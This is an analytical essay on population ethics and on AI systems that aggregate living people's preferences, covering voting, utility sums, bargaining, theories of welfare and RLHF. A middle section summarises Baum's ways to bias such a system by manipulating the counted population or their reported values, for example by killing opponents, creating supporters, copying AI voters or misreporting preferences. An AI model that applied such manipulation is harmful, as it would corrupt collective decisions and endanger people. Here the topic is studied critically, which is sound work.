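Suppose the three living people are Ines, Omar and Lena. Ines has a weight of 0.01, and Omar and Lena care only about their own lives. In Choice 1, Large gives Ines 9 + 8 = 17 and gives Omar and Lena 9 each, while Small gives everyone 10.

| Method | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | Large, by 35 to 30 | Ines's concern adds 8 and the living lose 3 |
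| Majority vote | Small, by 2 to 1 | Omar and Lena would each lose a point |
| Unanimity | whichever option is the default | each option has an opponent |
| Bargaining with payments | Large | Ines gains 7 and can make up two losses of 1 |

Voting leaves out how much people care, which sometimes favours new people. If Ines and Omar each had a weight of 0.0013 and Lena had zero, Large would win the vote by 2 to 1, but Small would have the higher sum, 30 to 29.08.

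Adding up utilities takes into account how strongly people feel, but only if we can compare strength of feeling between people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that utility theory can justify such comparisons without further moral argument. The result in the table depends on such a comparison. If Ines's utility counted for a quarter as much as the others', her gain of 7 would count as only 1.75, less than the 2 points that Omar and Lena lose, and Small would win.

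Baum points out that many people have "protected" values that they refuse to trade off against anything else. One citizen might think that humanity must never stop having children, and another that nobody may ever bring a child into a suffering world. A system that measured the strength of these views could find that they are opposed and both infinitely strong. Its designers could cap the strength of preferences, but this would misrepresent both people's views.

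With three or more options, majority voting can produce a cycle in which every option loses to another, a problem that Baum traces to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Suppose we add an option called Vast, which creates ten thousand people. One voter ranks the options Small, Large, Vast, because they see every newcomer as a burden. A second ranks them Large, Vast, Small. A third thinks growth is worthwhile only if it is very large, and ranks them Vast, Small, Large. Small then beats Large, Large beats Vast and Vast beats Small, each by 2 to 1. Parfit found a similar cycle in the narrow view, but it came from who exists in each outcome rather than from what voters want.

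Some AI developers combine people's preferences without deliberately choosing a voting rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a model on judgements, usually pooled from many people, about which of two responses is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a proof that this amounts to a Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, also observe that work on aligning AI with human values tends to aggregate people's views, often implicitly.

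A Borda count can change the outcome of Choice 1 when someone adds options that are nobody's first choice. Suppose the three can also choose to have 8 each with a hundred people at 6, or 7 each with a hundred people at 5. Everyone prefers Large to both of these, but Ines prefers both to Small, so she ranks Small last. Small then gets 0 points from Ines and 3 each from Omar and Lena, for a total of 6. Large gets 3 points from Ines and 2 each from the others, for a total of 7, so it wins. The people who rate AI responses are not choosing populations, so this shows only what could happen if developers used the same method to choose populations.

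### Who pays in a bargain

Under unanimity, the default stands unless everyone agrees to change it, so Ines can block a move from Large to Small, and Omar or Lena can block a move from Small to Large. If Small is the default and people can transfer welfare to each other point for point, Ines can compensate the others for agreeing to Large. Suppose they split the gains equally, as the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining implies in this case. Large produces 5 more points of total utility than Small, so each person ends up with about 11.67 points. Since 8 of Ines's points come from her concern for the hundred, her own welfare is only about 3.67, while Omar and Lena each have about 11.67.

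If Large is the default instead, Omar and Lena would have to give Ines 7 points for her to accept Small. They would gain only 2 points from Small, so they let Large go ahead and no one transfers any points. The hundred people exist under either default, but Ines is much better off when she does not have to give up points to bring them into existence.

People who care about others are also easier to threaten. Suppose Omar and Lena can credibly threaten to leave everyone living at 10 and create a hundred people at level -5 unless Ines agrees to their terms. Carrying out the threat would bring them nothing, but it would reduce Ines's utility to 5. An equal split of the gains from that point still leads to Large, but it leaves Ines with a utility of 8.33 and her own welfare at only 0.33. She would have been better off if nobody had made the threat and they had all stayed with Small. Forethought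 gives the example of someone extorting money from an animal lover by threatening to mistreat animals, and warns that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the value of the future.

Bargaining works best when people want different kinds of things. Forethought imagines a society in which most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia and a small group of total utilitarians wants as much welfare as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way, the utilitarians could have every other galaxy within reach, and both groups would get nearly everything they want. This works because the majority would gain little from more galaxies, while the utilitarians value each additional galaxy as much as the last. Two groups that both valued galaxies the way the utilitarians do would probably have less to offer each other, because each could use whatever it gave up. If the society decided everything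 by majority vote, the majority could ban what the utilitarians want to do with the other galaxies.

### Two worlds with the same lives

Suppose Choice 1 arises in two worlds with the same people and the same welfare figures. Ines has a weight of 0.01 in the caring world and zero, like Omar and Lena, in the indifferent world. If we add up utilities, the present-preference rule favours Large in the caring world and Small in the indifferent one.

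On a person-affecting view, Large and Small must rank the same way in both worlds, because under each option everyone's life goes exactly as well in the caring world as in the indifferent one. The ranking must also be the same in both worlds under total utilitarianism. The rule therefore differs from all these views, even if its ranking matches one of theirs for as long as people's wishes stay the same.

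An actualist who counts non-existence as zero could agree with the rule in both worlds, because they approve of whichever option people choose. But their approval depends only on which option people end up with. If a dictator imposed Large on the indifferent world, the actualist would still approve of it, even though it would violate the rule.

The argument depends on Ines's welfare in Large being 9 in both worlds. Someone could reply that her life goes better when she gets the future she wants. If her concern for the hundred adds its full 8 points to her own welfare, the two worlds do not contain the same welfare, and a presentist in the caring world would favour Large by 35 to 30. Presentism would then agree with the rule, but only when the rule adds utilities. If the three people in the caring world vote instead, they still choose Small by 2 to 1.

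Many decisions should depend on what people happen to want. If a town would rather have a swimming pool than a park, that is a good reason to build the pool. It is less clear that the existence of a hundred good lives should depend on people's tastes in the same way. Someone who thinks Large is the better outcome will think that people in the indifferent world make a mistake by choosing Small, just as people in the caring world would.

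### Changing the result by changing the people

A choice that depends on people's wishes also gives others a reason to interfere with those wishes. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, catalogues the ways to interfere with an AI system that follows society's combined values. He groups them by whether they affect who counts as a member of society, how the system finds out what each member values, or how it combines the results. He defines manipulation as anything people do to shift the combined values in the direction they prefer, including honest persuasion and fraud.

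Baum's most extreme example is murder. If an AI system follows the values of everyone currently alive, someone can change its behaviour by killing the people who disagree with them. Without Ines, the sum in Choice 1 is 20 for Small and 18 for Large, so anyone who wants Small has a motive to kill her. The rule would count her wish to live if it also governed the decision to kill her, but the danger is that somebody else kills her and the system then counts only the survivors' wishes. Baum imagines one country that spends its money on building an AI system to serve all living humans, and another that spends its money on weapons and kills everyone in the first country, so that the system serves only the attackers.

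Past violence may have affected how much weight living people give to future generations. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples tend to value future generations and non-human life more than other populations do, and that without the genocides they suffered they would make up a much larger share of humanity. A system that counted everyone alive today would then give less weight to the future than if the genocides had not happened. Baum describes this as a principle of "might makes right". He supports the claim about Indigenous values with writing by Indigenous researchers on AI and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

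Creating supporters can swing a vote just as killing opponents can. If Ines raised three children who shared her values, Large would win by 4 to 2 once they were old enough to vote. Baum notes that governments have used fertility policy and forced sterilisation to change the make-up of their populations. He adds that if AI systems ever counted as members of society, someone could produce voters by copying software. Even if everyone is honest, it is hard to make decisions about population without influencing later votes, because the people created will have a say in the next decision.

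Changing people's minds is less violent, and sometimes a small change is enough. If A is 0.0035 in Choice 1, persuading one person to raise their weight by 0.0003 creates a hundred people. Baum considers ethics teaching and open debate good ways to change values, and propaganda and forced assimilation bad ones. People can also misreport what they want. If Omar pretends his weight is -0.01, he cancels out Ines's concern and gets Small. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that, under common conditions, no voting system removes the incentive to vote tactically.

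We need a standard to tell good persuasion from bad, or to say why killing Ines would be an unfair way to win. Baum argues that society's combined values cannot supply this standard, because the manipulation changes them. In a dictatorship whose laws did not come from its people's choices, for instance, only an independent ethical theory could explain why killing people to influence the system was wrong.

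Baum accepts that people could also manipulate a system that maximised happiness, by changing how much happiness beings can feel. But a presentist at least counts Ines's death as a loss when someone is deciding whether to kill her, and killing her would not change the presentist's ethics.

### A fair procedure and the right answer

A defender of the present-preference rule can reply to these objections that the rule is meant to give people who disagree a fair way to reach a decision, not to reveal which outcome is best. The defender can compare it to an election, whose result we do not think is meaningless just because the voters might have chosen badly.

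Gabriel argues along these lines that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, they could not expect to persuade everyone of it, since reasonable people hold different views about value. Building the theory into a powerful AI system would then mean imposing it on people who reject it. He would rather look for principles that people with different beliefs could all accept as fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the procedure an AI system uses to make decisions from the standard that makes a decision right. They treat the preferences people report as information about what matters, and suggest choosing whichever procedure best serves the standards we care about.

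This reply answers part of the objection. Someone who says only that Small was the fair choice in the indifferent world is not claiming that a hundred good lives are worthless because three people don't care about them. But they also can't claim that the rule is a person-affecting ethics, or an ethics of population at all, because it no longer determines which outcome is better.

The reply is also more convincing in Choice 1 than in Choice 3, because it depends on the idea that nobody should have other people's values imposed on them. If Ines, Omar and Lena choose Small in Choice 1, only they have to live with the result. In Choice 3, however, both adding up their utilities (31 to 30) and voting (2 to 1) lead them to choose Misery. A hundred people then have lives worse than nothing because of a procedure they had no part in. Even if the procedure was fair to the three, it does not follow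 that it was fair to the hundred.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that even if most users would enjoy an AI system that reproduced copyrighted stories, developers could give the copyright holders a veto. A defender of the rule could similarly refuse any option that creates people with miserable lives, even if present people prefer it. This would rule out Misery, but it would rely on a moral judgement about those people's welfare, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

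Fairness also does not determine which procedure to use. A majority vote gives everyone an equal say, adding up utilities gives more influence to those who care most, and bargaining ensures that nobody loses by the agreement. These respectable principles lead to different results in Choice 1. A designer who wanted more people could pick the sum, and one who wanted fewer could pick the vote. Baum warns that designers can choose an ethically defensible method for an indefensible reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest picking the procedure that best serves the right standard, but to do that we would first need some idea of whether Large is better than Small.

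Gabriel thinks the result of a fair procedure is still open to criticism. He argues that because people in the past accepted serious injustices, and we may be making similar mistakes, it would be wrong to tie AI too closely to present morality. This is a reason to prefer decisions that people can later correct. If Ines, Omar and Lena choose Small this year, they may still be able to choose Large next year. But if everyone takes Parfit's treatment, which gives them a thousand years of life without children, they can never reverse the decision, and no later generation will exist to judge it.

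## Which preferences count, and what welfare is

In the figures so far, what Ines wants has been separate from how well her life goes. Whether her concern for the hundred is really separate from her welfare depends on what welfare is.

Suppose Ines becomes a total utilitarian and wants each point of a newcomer's welfare as much as a point of her own. Her weight is now 1, so Large gives her a utility of 9 + 800 = 809. Omar and Lena still care only about their own lives. If people's welfare depends only on how far the world is as they want it, Ines's welfare is also 809. A presentist who adds up the welfare of the three living people then gets 809 + 9 + 9 = 827 for Large and 30 for Small. The total view gives the same figures, even though the presentist counts none of the hundred newcomers. If Ines's welfare instead stays at 9, the presentist gets 27 for Large and prefers Small, while the rule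 still favours Large by 827 to 30.

### Theories of welfare

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit 1984) gives the usual classification of theories of welfare. On a hedonistic theory, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On a desire-fulfilment theory, it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. On an objective list theory, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The good things might include knowledge, developing one's abilities, and having children and being a good parent.

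For a hedonist, Large benefits Ines only if it improves her experiences. If she would enjoy watching the hundred thrive, her 9 already includes that enjoyment, and if they will live after her death, she gets nothing from them. Parfit thinks hedonists, while still counting only experiences, should measure how good an experience is by how much the person prefers it. He uses the philosopher James Griffin's example of Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric.

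On an objective-list theory, too, Ines's wish for the hundred is not part of her welfare. If parenthood is on the list, raising one of the hundred might benefit her, but that benefit would not depend on her wanting a child.

Desire theorists disagree about which desires count toward welfare. On the unrestricted theory, all of them do, so Ines's welfare in Large is 809. On what Parfit calls the Success Theory, only desires about one's own life count. He imagines an exile who cannot contact his children and wants their lives to go well. If an avalanche kills one of them and he never finds out, the Success Theory does not imply that his life has gone worse. But if he tried hard to prepare his children for life and their lives go badly because of his mistakes, he has failed to be a successful parent, which he wanted very much, and his life has gone worse even if he never knows. Parfit thinks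 Success Theorists should accept this even if the children's troubles begin after the father's death.

The Success Theory therefore gives some living people a stake in the distant future. An engineer who devotes her career to making a nuclear waste store safe for ten thousand years has a worse life if it leaks in the year 5000 because of her error. The leak doesn't make life worse for her neighbour, who only hopes that people will be safe in 5000. A presentist who accepts the Success Theory has a reason to protect the store for the engineer's sake, but it's much weaker than the reason that the welfare of people living near the store in 5000 would give if it counted.

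### The stranger on the train

Parfit rejects the unrestricted theory because of the following case. He meets a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger recovers. The unrestricted theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible. Philosophers call the man the stranger on the train because an earlier version of the case in Parfit's book begins with a meeting on a train, as Heathwood explains in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*.

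*Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) discusses such "remote" desires, whose objects seem too unrelated to someone's life to affect their welfare. One example is the desire that people centuries from now flourish, so the objection applies to the desire that would make presentism agree with the present-preference rule about the far future. The table applies several replies to the case of Ines, who wants a future century to flourish but will never see it.

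| Proposal | Which desires affect welfare | Does the century benefit Ines? |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's Success Theory | those about one's own life | only if she tried to bring it about and wanted to succeed |
| Mark Overvold | those for things that cannot happen unless one exists at the time | no |
| James Griffin | those that involve one's central ends | yes, if it is one of hers |
| Heathwood's awareness requirement | those one knows or believes to be satisfied | not unless she believes it will happen |
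| Mark Lukas | all, though remote ones are usually few and weak | yes, usually a little |
| Yu | all, including an easily overlooked desire to know how things turn out | yes, but she also has a frustrated desire to know |

The restrictions tend to exclude too much. A football fan may want her team to win as strongly as she wants anything in her own life, and Heathwood thinks a win is a good thing in her life. Overvold has to deny this because the team could win without her. A Success Theorist also has to deny it if the fan's desire is not about her own life. The awareness requirement gives the right answer about the fan. But Yu imagines two businessmen who want love and respect and have no opinion about whether they get it. Only one of them is loved and respected, and his life seems to go better, although neither is aware of any difference.

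Lukas accepts that the stranger's recovery benefits Parfit and says we overlook the benefit because it is so small. Yu replies with a case in which Parfit often meets strangers and strongly wants each of them to recover. If they all do, Lukas has to say that Parfit benefits a great deal. The same reply applies to a living total utilitarian such as Ines. If the hundred will live after her death, 800 of her 809 points come from people she never meets, so her remote desire is her strongest. It is hard to believe that their existence makes her life about eighty times as good as it would have been in Small. According to Heathwood, the problem of remote desires still has no generally accepted solution.

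### Self-sacrifice

*Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood 2011) sets out and answers a different objection, from Overvold. A father with little money and a large life insurance policy wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. He kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The sons collect the money, finish college and lead very happy lives. If he had lived, he would have had a long and satisfying life, and his sons would have done a little less well. He knew all this when he chose.

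To sacrifice oneself is to knowingly choose something worse for oneself than an available alternative. The father seems to have done this. But if the best life for someone is the one they prefer when fully informed, the life he chose was best for him, so he sacrificed nothing. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever sacrifice themselves. In the bargain over Choice 1, when Ines's weight was 0.01, she paid Omar and Lena until her welfare was about 3.67 and theirs was about 11.67 each. On this theory her welfare is also 11.67, so she is no worse off than they are.

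Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, argues that a moral theory based on such an account of welfare also penalises people for being fair. He uses the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a cake to be divided between Desdemona and Iago. Iago wants all of it. Desdemona would eagerly eat the whole cake if the only alternative were to waste it, but she prefers an equal split because she thinks it is fair. If we treat both preferences as measures of self-interest and split the difference, she gets a quarter. Each time she accepts the result as the moral division, her preference changes to match it, and splitting the difference again halves her share, to an eighth and then a sixteenth.

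Heathwood thinks an unrestricted theory can allow for self-sacrifice if it adds up the satisfactions and frustrations of every desire the father would have during each life, instead of asking which life he prefers. The short life satisfies one very strong desire, while the long one satisfies many desires over several decades. The long life can therefore be better for him even though he prefers the short one, and the theory doesn't have to exclude any desire.

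But this reply also separates presentism from the present-preference rule. Suppose Ines, with a weight of 0.01, now wants the hundred to exist but would lose interest in them within a few years. Under the rule, her present wish adds 8 to her utility, so Large wins by 35 to 30. A presentist who adds up desires over a lifetime might find that getting her wish adds only 2 to her welfare, and would pick Small by 30 to 29. To keep the two in agreement, we have to measure people's welfare solely by what they now want, which is the form of the theory that rules out self-sacrifice.

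Parfit has another objection to adding up desires. Suppose someone injects you with a drag-free supply of a drug that gives you a strong desire for another dose every morning, and supplies the doses for life. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful. If we add up desires, your many satisfied ones could outweigh your regret at being addicted, so the person has made you better off. By the same method, a government could make its citizens better off by giving them a strong daily desire for whatever future it was going to produce anyway. Parfit prefers to count only desires about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. But if we count the father's preference for the whole life in which his sons do well, we again have trouble explaining what he gave up.

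Choices about population can also change what people want. Suppose Parfit's treatment, which gives people a thousand childless years, also makes them stop caring whether humanity continues. The present-preference rule would ban the treatment if people today want it banned. A desire theorist could instead judge each outcome by the desires people would have in it, and then the treatment would leave no desire for descendants unfulfilled. Parfit supports judging outcomes this way, because someone may be glad to have stayed at home reading *King Lear* but would have been just as glad to have gone to a party. A case from Heathwood might persuade us otherwise. A billionaire offers to replace your friends, career and city with ones that don't appeal to you at all, and to give you a pill that makes you want them. If we refuse on your behalf because you don't want that life now, we give your present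 desires special authority, as the rule does.

### Personal and external preferences

Someone can accept that Ines's concern for the hundred is not part of her welfare and still think a government should count it because it is what she wants. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought governments should leave out such wishes. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) examines his distinction between personal preferences, which are about one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and external preferences, which are about what other people get. A white applicant may support a segregated law school because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. A preference based on special fondness for people like oneself is also external.

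Dworkin's argument is about equality. Utilitarianism is attractive because it weighs everyone's wishes equally. Suppose Ann and Ben both want a scholarship. If ten of Ann's friends also want her to get it, and we count their wishes equally, she wins by eleven to one, even though she needs it no more than Ben does. Her chances then depend on how much other people like her, which Dworkin called double counting.

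The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart replied that leaving out the friends' wishes is "undercounting", since it denies equal respect to the people who hold them. Edwin Baker called it "half counting". Chang agrees with them that Dworkin's label begs the question, because the counting seems double only if we have already decided that external preferences should not count. Dworkin later said that the label summarised his argument and was not meant to replace it.

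Dworkin's fuller argument uses the example of a Nazi who wants Jews to have less because they are Jews. Dworkin thinks a utilitarian cannot treat this wish as just another preference, because it contradicts the equality on which utilitarian counting rests. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) replies that if the wish prevailed in a utilitarian count, it would prevail on utilitarian grounds, which would undermine the Nazi's own theory. Chang also sees no strict contradiction, but finds it odd for a utilitarian to become partly a pollster, harming some people to satisfy opinions the utilitarian thinks are baseless. Similarly, a government that rejects Benatar's view that birth is a harm would create fewer people because some of its citizens accept that view.

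Many people respond to cruel preferences by giving potential victims rights. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, thinks we should first see whether we can clean up the preferences themselves. As Chang explains, Goodin would use "input filters", which leave certain kinds of preference out of the sum. He justifies these filters by our original reasons for adding up preferences.

Such filters vary in how much they remove. Harsanyi originally excluded only antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice, because utilitarianism rests on goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. This would have stopped one person's ill will from defeating Bonus, the option that made everyone alive better off and created a hundred happy people, while keeping Ines's concern. Harsanyi later accepted Dworkin's exclusion of all external preferences, including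 altruistic ones. Chang adds that giving hostile preferences less weight is not enough, because a large enough majority would still outweigh its victims.

Chang thinks Dworkin goes too far in also excluding an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. A planner who ignored such wishes would have a reason to discourage environmentalists from recycling. Chang would count people's moral beliefs when they affect how they want to live, but not when they concern how others should live. For example, he would count a couple's wish to have only one child for the sake of the climate, but not their wish for a law limiting everyone else to one child.

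*Preference, an entry in The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy*, mentions critics' doubts about where to draw the line between personal and external preferences. The line is especially hard to draw in population choices. Wanting to be a mother concerns one's own life but also requires someone else to exist. A man who wants grandchildren may want to play with them, or may want his daughter to have the family she hopes for. Ines's wish for the hundred does not fit easily on either side, because it is not about how to share things among people who will exist anyway. It is an impersonal preference, about how the world goes apart from any effect on her or people close to her, so a filter meant to leave only self-regarding preferences has to remove it too.

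### Counting people who have no vote

Ann's friends could add to her vote because she already had one, whereas the hundred in Choice 1 have none. This difference seems important, but Dworkin's examples concern people who already exist, so applying his charge to possible people is an inference from his argument.

Suppose a government adds up everyone's welfare, including that of the hundred, and then also counts Ines's concern for them at a weight of 0.01. Large gets 27 + 800 + 8 = 835. This counts the welfare of the hundred twice, once as their own and again, at a hundredth of its size, through Ines. Under the present-preference rule, Large gets only 27 + 8 = 35, and the hundred's welfare appears only in the 8. There is no double counting to correct, and removing the 8 would reduce their weight from a hundredth of a living person's to zero.

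Sobel's answer to the cake problem supports this. He thinks people should decide which of their concerns get weight once they know how the procedure will combine them. Desdemona could then report her own liking for cake and leave fairness to the procedure. Likewise, Ines could report only her own welfare to a government that already counted the hundred. But the present-preference rule leaves them out, so she has a good reason to report her concern for them as well.

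Dworkin's defenders can reply that Omar and Lena each lose a point because Ines cares about the hundred, so their chances depend on her sympathies, just as Ben's depended on Ann's friends. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the hundred have a claim of their own. If their welfare matters morally, Ines is speaking for people who cannot speak for themselves, as a parent does for a baby. If it does not, she is asking Omar and Lena to each give up a point for the kind of world she likes. We therefore cannot decide whether to count her preference without taking a view on the question in population ethics that the rule was supposed to leave to living people.

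Even if newcomers have no vote, they can be counted multiple times if enough living people care about them. To avoid this, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng would ignore concern for others altogether. A milder remedy would limit each newcomer's combined weight to that of one living person.

### What an AI system learns from people's choices

Most developers do not explicitly decide whether to count external preferences. They train a system on people's choices or judgements, which may not be what they want the system to serve.

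Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish welfare preferences, which concern only one's own welfare, from all-things-considered preferences, which include moral and social considerations. Elicited preferences are their term for whatever a developer gathers when applying a training method. With a weight of 0.01, Ines has a welfare preference for Small, where she gets 10 instead of 9, and an all-things-considered preference for Large. Her elicited preference depends on what developers ask. If they ask all three people which option they would enjoy more and measure how strongly they feel, Small has the higher total, 30 to 27, as it does for a presentist. If they ask which option is better overall, Large has the higher total, 35 to 30.

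Developers often ask neither question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they typically ask people whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the answers "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, because people are judging the response against a particular standard. Someone can call an essay well argued without wanting its conclusion to be true. If a system trained this way gave a balanced answer about Choice 1, this might show only that people rate balanced answers highly, not that they are undecided between Small and Large.

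Other methods infer what people want from what they do. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, many of these rely on a model called Boltzmann rationality, in which people usually choose what they want most but sometimes make mistakes. With two options, the chance that Ines picks Large is:

P(Large) = 1 / (1 + exp(-β × [u(Large) - u(Small)]))

Here u is her utility and β measures how reliably she chooses what she wants. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always picking the option with the higher utility. If her utility is 17 for Large and 10 for Small, and β is 0.2, she picks Large about 80 per cent of the time. An entirely selfish person with the same β, whose own welfare was 17 in Large and 10 in Small, would pick it equally often, so a developer who saw only these choices could not tell the two people apart.

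With more choices to observe, the developer could infer that Ines cares about the newcomers if her preference changes with their number while her own circumstances stay the same. But no choice can show whether that concern is part of her welfare, because a hedonist and an unrestricted desire theorist could agree on everything she would ever choose and still disagree about how well her life goes.

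Choices may also reveal too little about desire. *Which Desires are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2017) distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from finding it genuinely appealing, and argues that the distinction matters for welfare. Ines might vote for Large purely out of duty and find nothing appealing in it. Her vote would look the same as an enthusiast's but might tell us much less about what is good for her.

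### When the rule agrees with presentism

The present-preference rule gives the same ranking as presentism in every choice if it adds up utilities and each living person's utility equals their welfare. There are several ways to make this true.

If we accept the unrestricted theory of welfare, everything a living person wants is part of that person's welfare. We must also count only what people want now, not what they would want later or under the other option. We then have to accept that the stranger's recovery benefits Parfit and that the father sacrifices nothing. Presentism also loses much of its appeal. Someone may hold it because they think living people should not have to give anything up for people who may never exist. But on the unrestricted theory, Omar and Lena may have to give up a point each because Ines happens to be a total utilitarian. The theory also implies that a person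 with a weight of -0.01 gains two points of welfare from the suffering of the hundred people in Misery.

The rule of obeying present people's preferences also agrees with presentism if living people care only about their own lives and want what is best for themselves. This requires no controversial theory of welfare, but the agreement then depends on facts about people that can change. The two can also agree in a particular choice because concern for future people is too weak to pass the threshold, but they may disagree in the next choice. Anyone who defends the rule as a form of presentism on this basis has to assume that hardly anyone cares about future people for their own sake, and has to expect the agreement to end if enough people start to care.

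A filter that removes every preference that is not self-regarding can produce the agreement, but only if the remaining preferences measure welfare. They do on the Success Theory, but may not on an objective list theory. Parfit illustrates this with John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, though he could do important work in applied mathematics. The filter keeps his preference because it is self-regarding, but a presentist with an objective list could think that mathematics would be better for him.

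The filter also removes compassion. In Choice 3, suppose the living put a combined weight of 0.02 on new people's welfare. Misery then scores 33 - 4 = 29 and loses to Small, which scores 30. If the filter removes this concern, Misery wins by 33 to 30, and a hundred people get lives worse than nothing, which the living would have spared them.

A strict filter can even select an outcome that everyone alive opposes. If Ines, Omar and Lena each have a weight of 0.01, Large gives each of them a utility of 17 and Small gives each of them 10, so all three want Large. Filtering reduces Large to 9 each, so Small wins by 30 to 27. Chang would avoid this by giving priority to whatever everyone prefers and using fairness principles, such as the exclusion of external preferences, only when people disagree. The three would then get Large, and the filtered rule would no longer match presentism.

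## Future people who have no vote

In Choice 3, Ines, Omar and Lena can live at 10 each and create nobody, or live at 11 each and create a hundred people at -2 (Misery). If they care only about their own lives, all three want Misery. A government would then choose Misery whether it added up their utilities, held a vote or required unanimity. The hundred cannot object, because none of them exists until after the decision. Presentism also favours Misery, by 33 to 30.

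### The procreation asymmetry

You don't have to be a total utilitarian to reject Misery. Many philosophers reject it because they accept the procreation asymmetry. As Pummer states it, we are not morally required to create happy people just because they would be happy, but we are required not to create miserable people, because they would be miserable. He imagines one button that would create Eve, with sixty years of happiness and no suffering, and another that would create Zeke, with sixty years of suffering and no happiness. Neither button affects anyone else. You may leave Eve's button alone, but it would be wrong to press Zeke's.

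Pummer explains the difference by asking who could complain. If you create Zeke, he can object to his miserable life, but if you don't create Eve, she never exists to object. In Choice 3, each of the hundred people in Misery could complain as Zeke could. The living could complain about Small, but they lose only 3 points in total, while the hundred people's lives total 200 points below zero. In Choice 1, the living could complain about Large and nobody could complain about Small. Someone who weighs complaints by their size can therefore choose Small in both cases.

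The asymmetry gives a reason against creating miserable lives, but other reasons can outweigh it. If each of the hundred were at -0.02, their complaints would add up to only 2 points, and a person who compared only the totals would accept Misery for the sake of the living.

The philosopher Timothy Sprigge objected that if Zeke has grounds for complaint, Eve would have grounds for gratitude, and it is unclear why only complaints should matter. Pummer accepts that his explanation treats the two differently, but he says many people find this a compelling way to think about wrongness in general. Nils Holtug, another philosopher, objected with a case in which the last people on Earth could repopulate it with billions of happy people, but would inevitably create a few miserable people too. If misery counts against creating people and happiness counts for nothing, the last people should let humanity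 die out. Pummer can answer this, because on his view happiness can justify creating people even though it never requires us to. But that justification isn't available in Choice 3, because each of the hundred people created in Misery has a life worse than nothing.

A view can be narrow without including the asymmetry. The hundred do not exist in Small, so on a strict narrow view Misery is worse for nobody and better for three people. To protect the hundred, a narrow view must add that a life can be bad for the person living it even if that person exists in no other outcome. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit discussed a narrow principle with this addition, which condemns what would be bad for people as well as what would be worse for them.

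In Choice 3, actualists who score non-existence as zero will regret either decision, because whichever option the living choose is worse than the other. If they choose Misery, the hundred are actual, and Small scores 30 to Misery's -167. If they choose Small, only the three are actual, and Misery scores 33 to Small's 30. In Choice 1, by contrast, each option was best if chosen.

### How much the living would have to care

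The present-preference rule can also reject Misery, but only if living people want to prevent it. If we add up utilities, the combined weight they give the hundred must exceed the threshold of 0.015.

The vote also depends on how that concern is spread. If each of the three has a weight of 0.0051, all three vote for Small. If Ines has a weight of 0.016 and the others have none, Small still wins on the sum, by 30 to 29.8, but Misery wins the vote 2 to 1.

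Ines could offer Omar and Lena some of her welfare. With Misery as the default and the gains split equally, she would give each of them about 1.07 points on top of what they have in Small, leaving her with about 7.87 and each of them with about 11.07. A person who accepts the asymmetry would find this transfer odd, because Omar and Lena had no right to create the hundred miserable lives.

Living people could share the asymmetry as a preference, caring nothing about creating happy people but strongly wanting to prevent misery. Following the rule would then mean choosing Small in both Choice 1 and Choice 3, as Pummer's view allows. But the rule would protect Zeke only as long as people cared about his suffering, while his complaint does not depend on whether anyone alive before him cared.

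### People who will exist anyway

Suppose we change Choice 2 so that the same hundred people will exist whichever option the living choose. They will have 8 each under Careful and 3 each under Careless. As before, the three living people will have 9 each under Careful and 10 each under Careless. A town council faces a similar choice if it must decide in May whether to pay for a test that would catch a treatable disease in babies due in June.

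The non-identity problem no longer arises, because the hundred people who get 3 under Careless would otherwise have had 8. On a narrow view, each of them now counts as losing 5 points. The table compares the verdicts, and any totals in it are sums of welfare.

| View | Choice 3 | Choice 2 with the same hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Misery, 33 to 30 | Careless, 30 to 27 |
| Present-preference rule, purely self-regarding wishes | Misery | Careless |
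| Necessitarianism | Misery, 33 to 30 | Careful, 827 to 330 |
| Narrow view with the asymmetry added | Small | Careful |
| Actualism, with non-existence scored as zero | whichever is not chosen | Careful, 827 to 330 |
| Two-Tier View, existence weighted below 0.015 | Misery | Careful |
| Wide Collective Principle and total view | Small, 30 to -167 | Careful, 827 to 330 |

If living people cared only about themselves, a government that obeyed them would act like a presentist, giving weight only to people alive now. Necessitarians would agree with it about people whose existence depends on our choices, but not about future people who will exist whatever we choose. So even in this case, most people who hold person-affecting views would disagree with the government about next month's babies.

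The present-preference rule itself does not distinguish between a version where Careful and Careless contain the same hundred people and one where they contain different people. In the simple model, living people care about the total welfare of whoever the choice creates, so the rule selects Careful in both versions if their combined weight is above 0.006. A necessitarian chooses differently in the two versions. Living people could too, if they cared more about harming a particular future person than about creating a less happy one, but the rule does not require them to.

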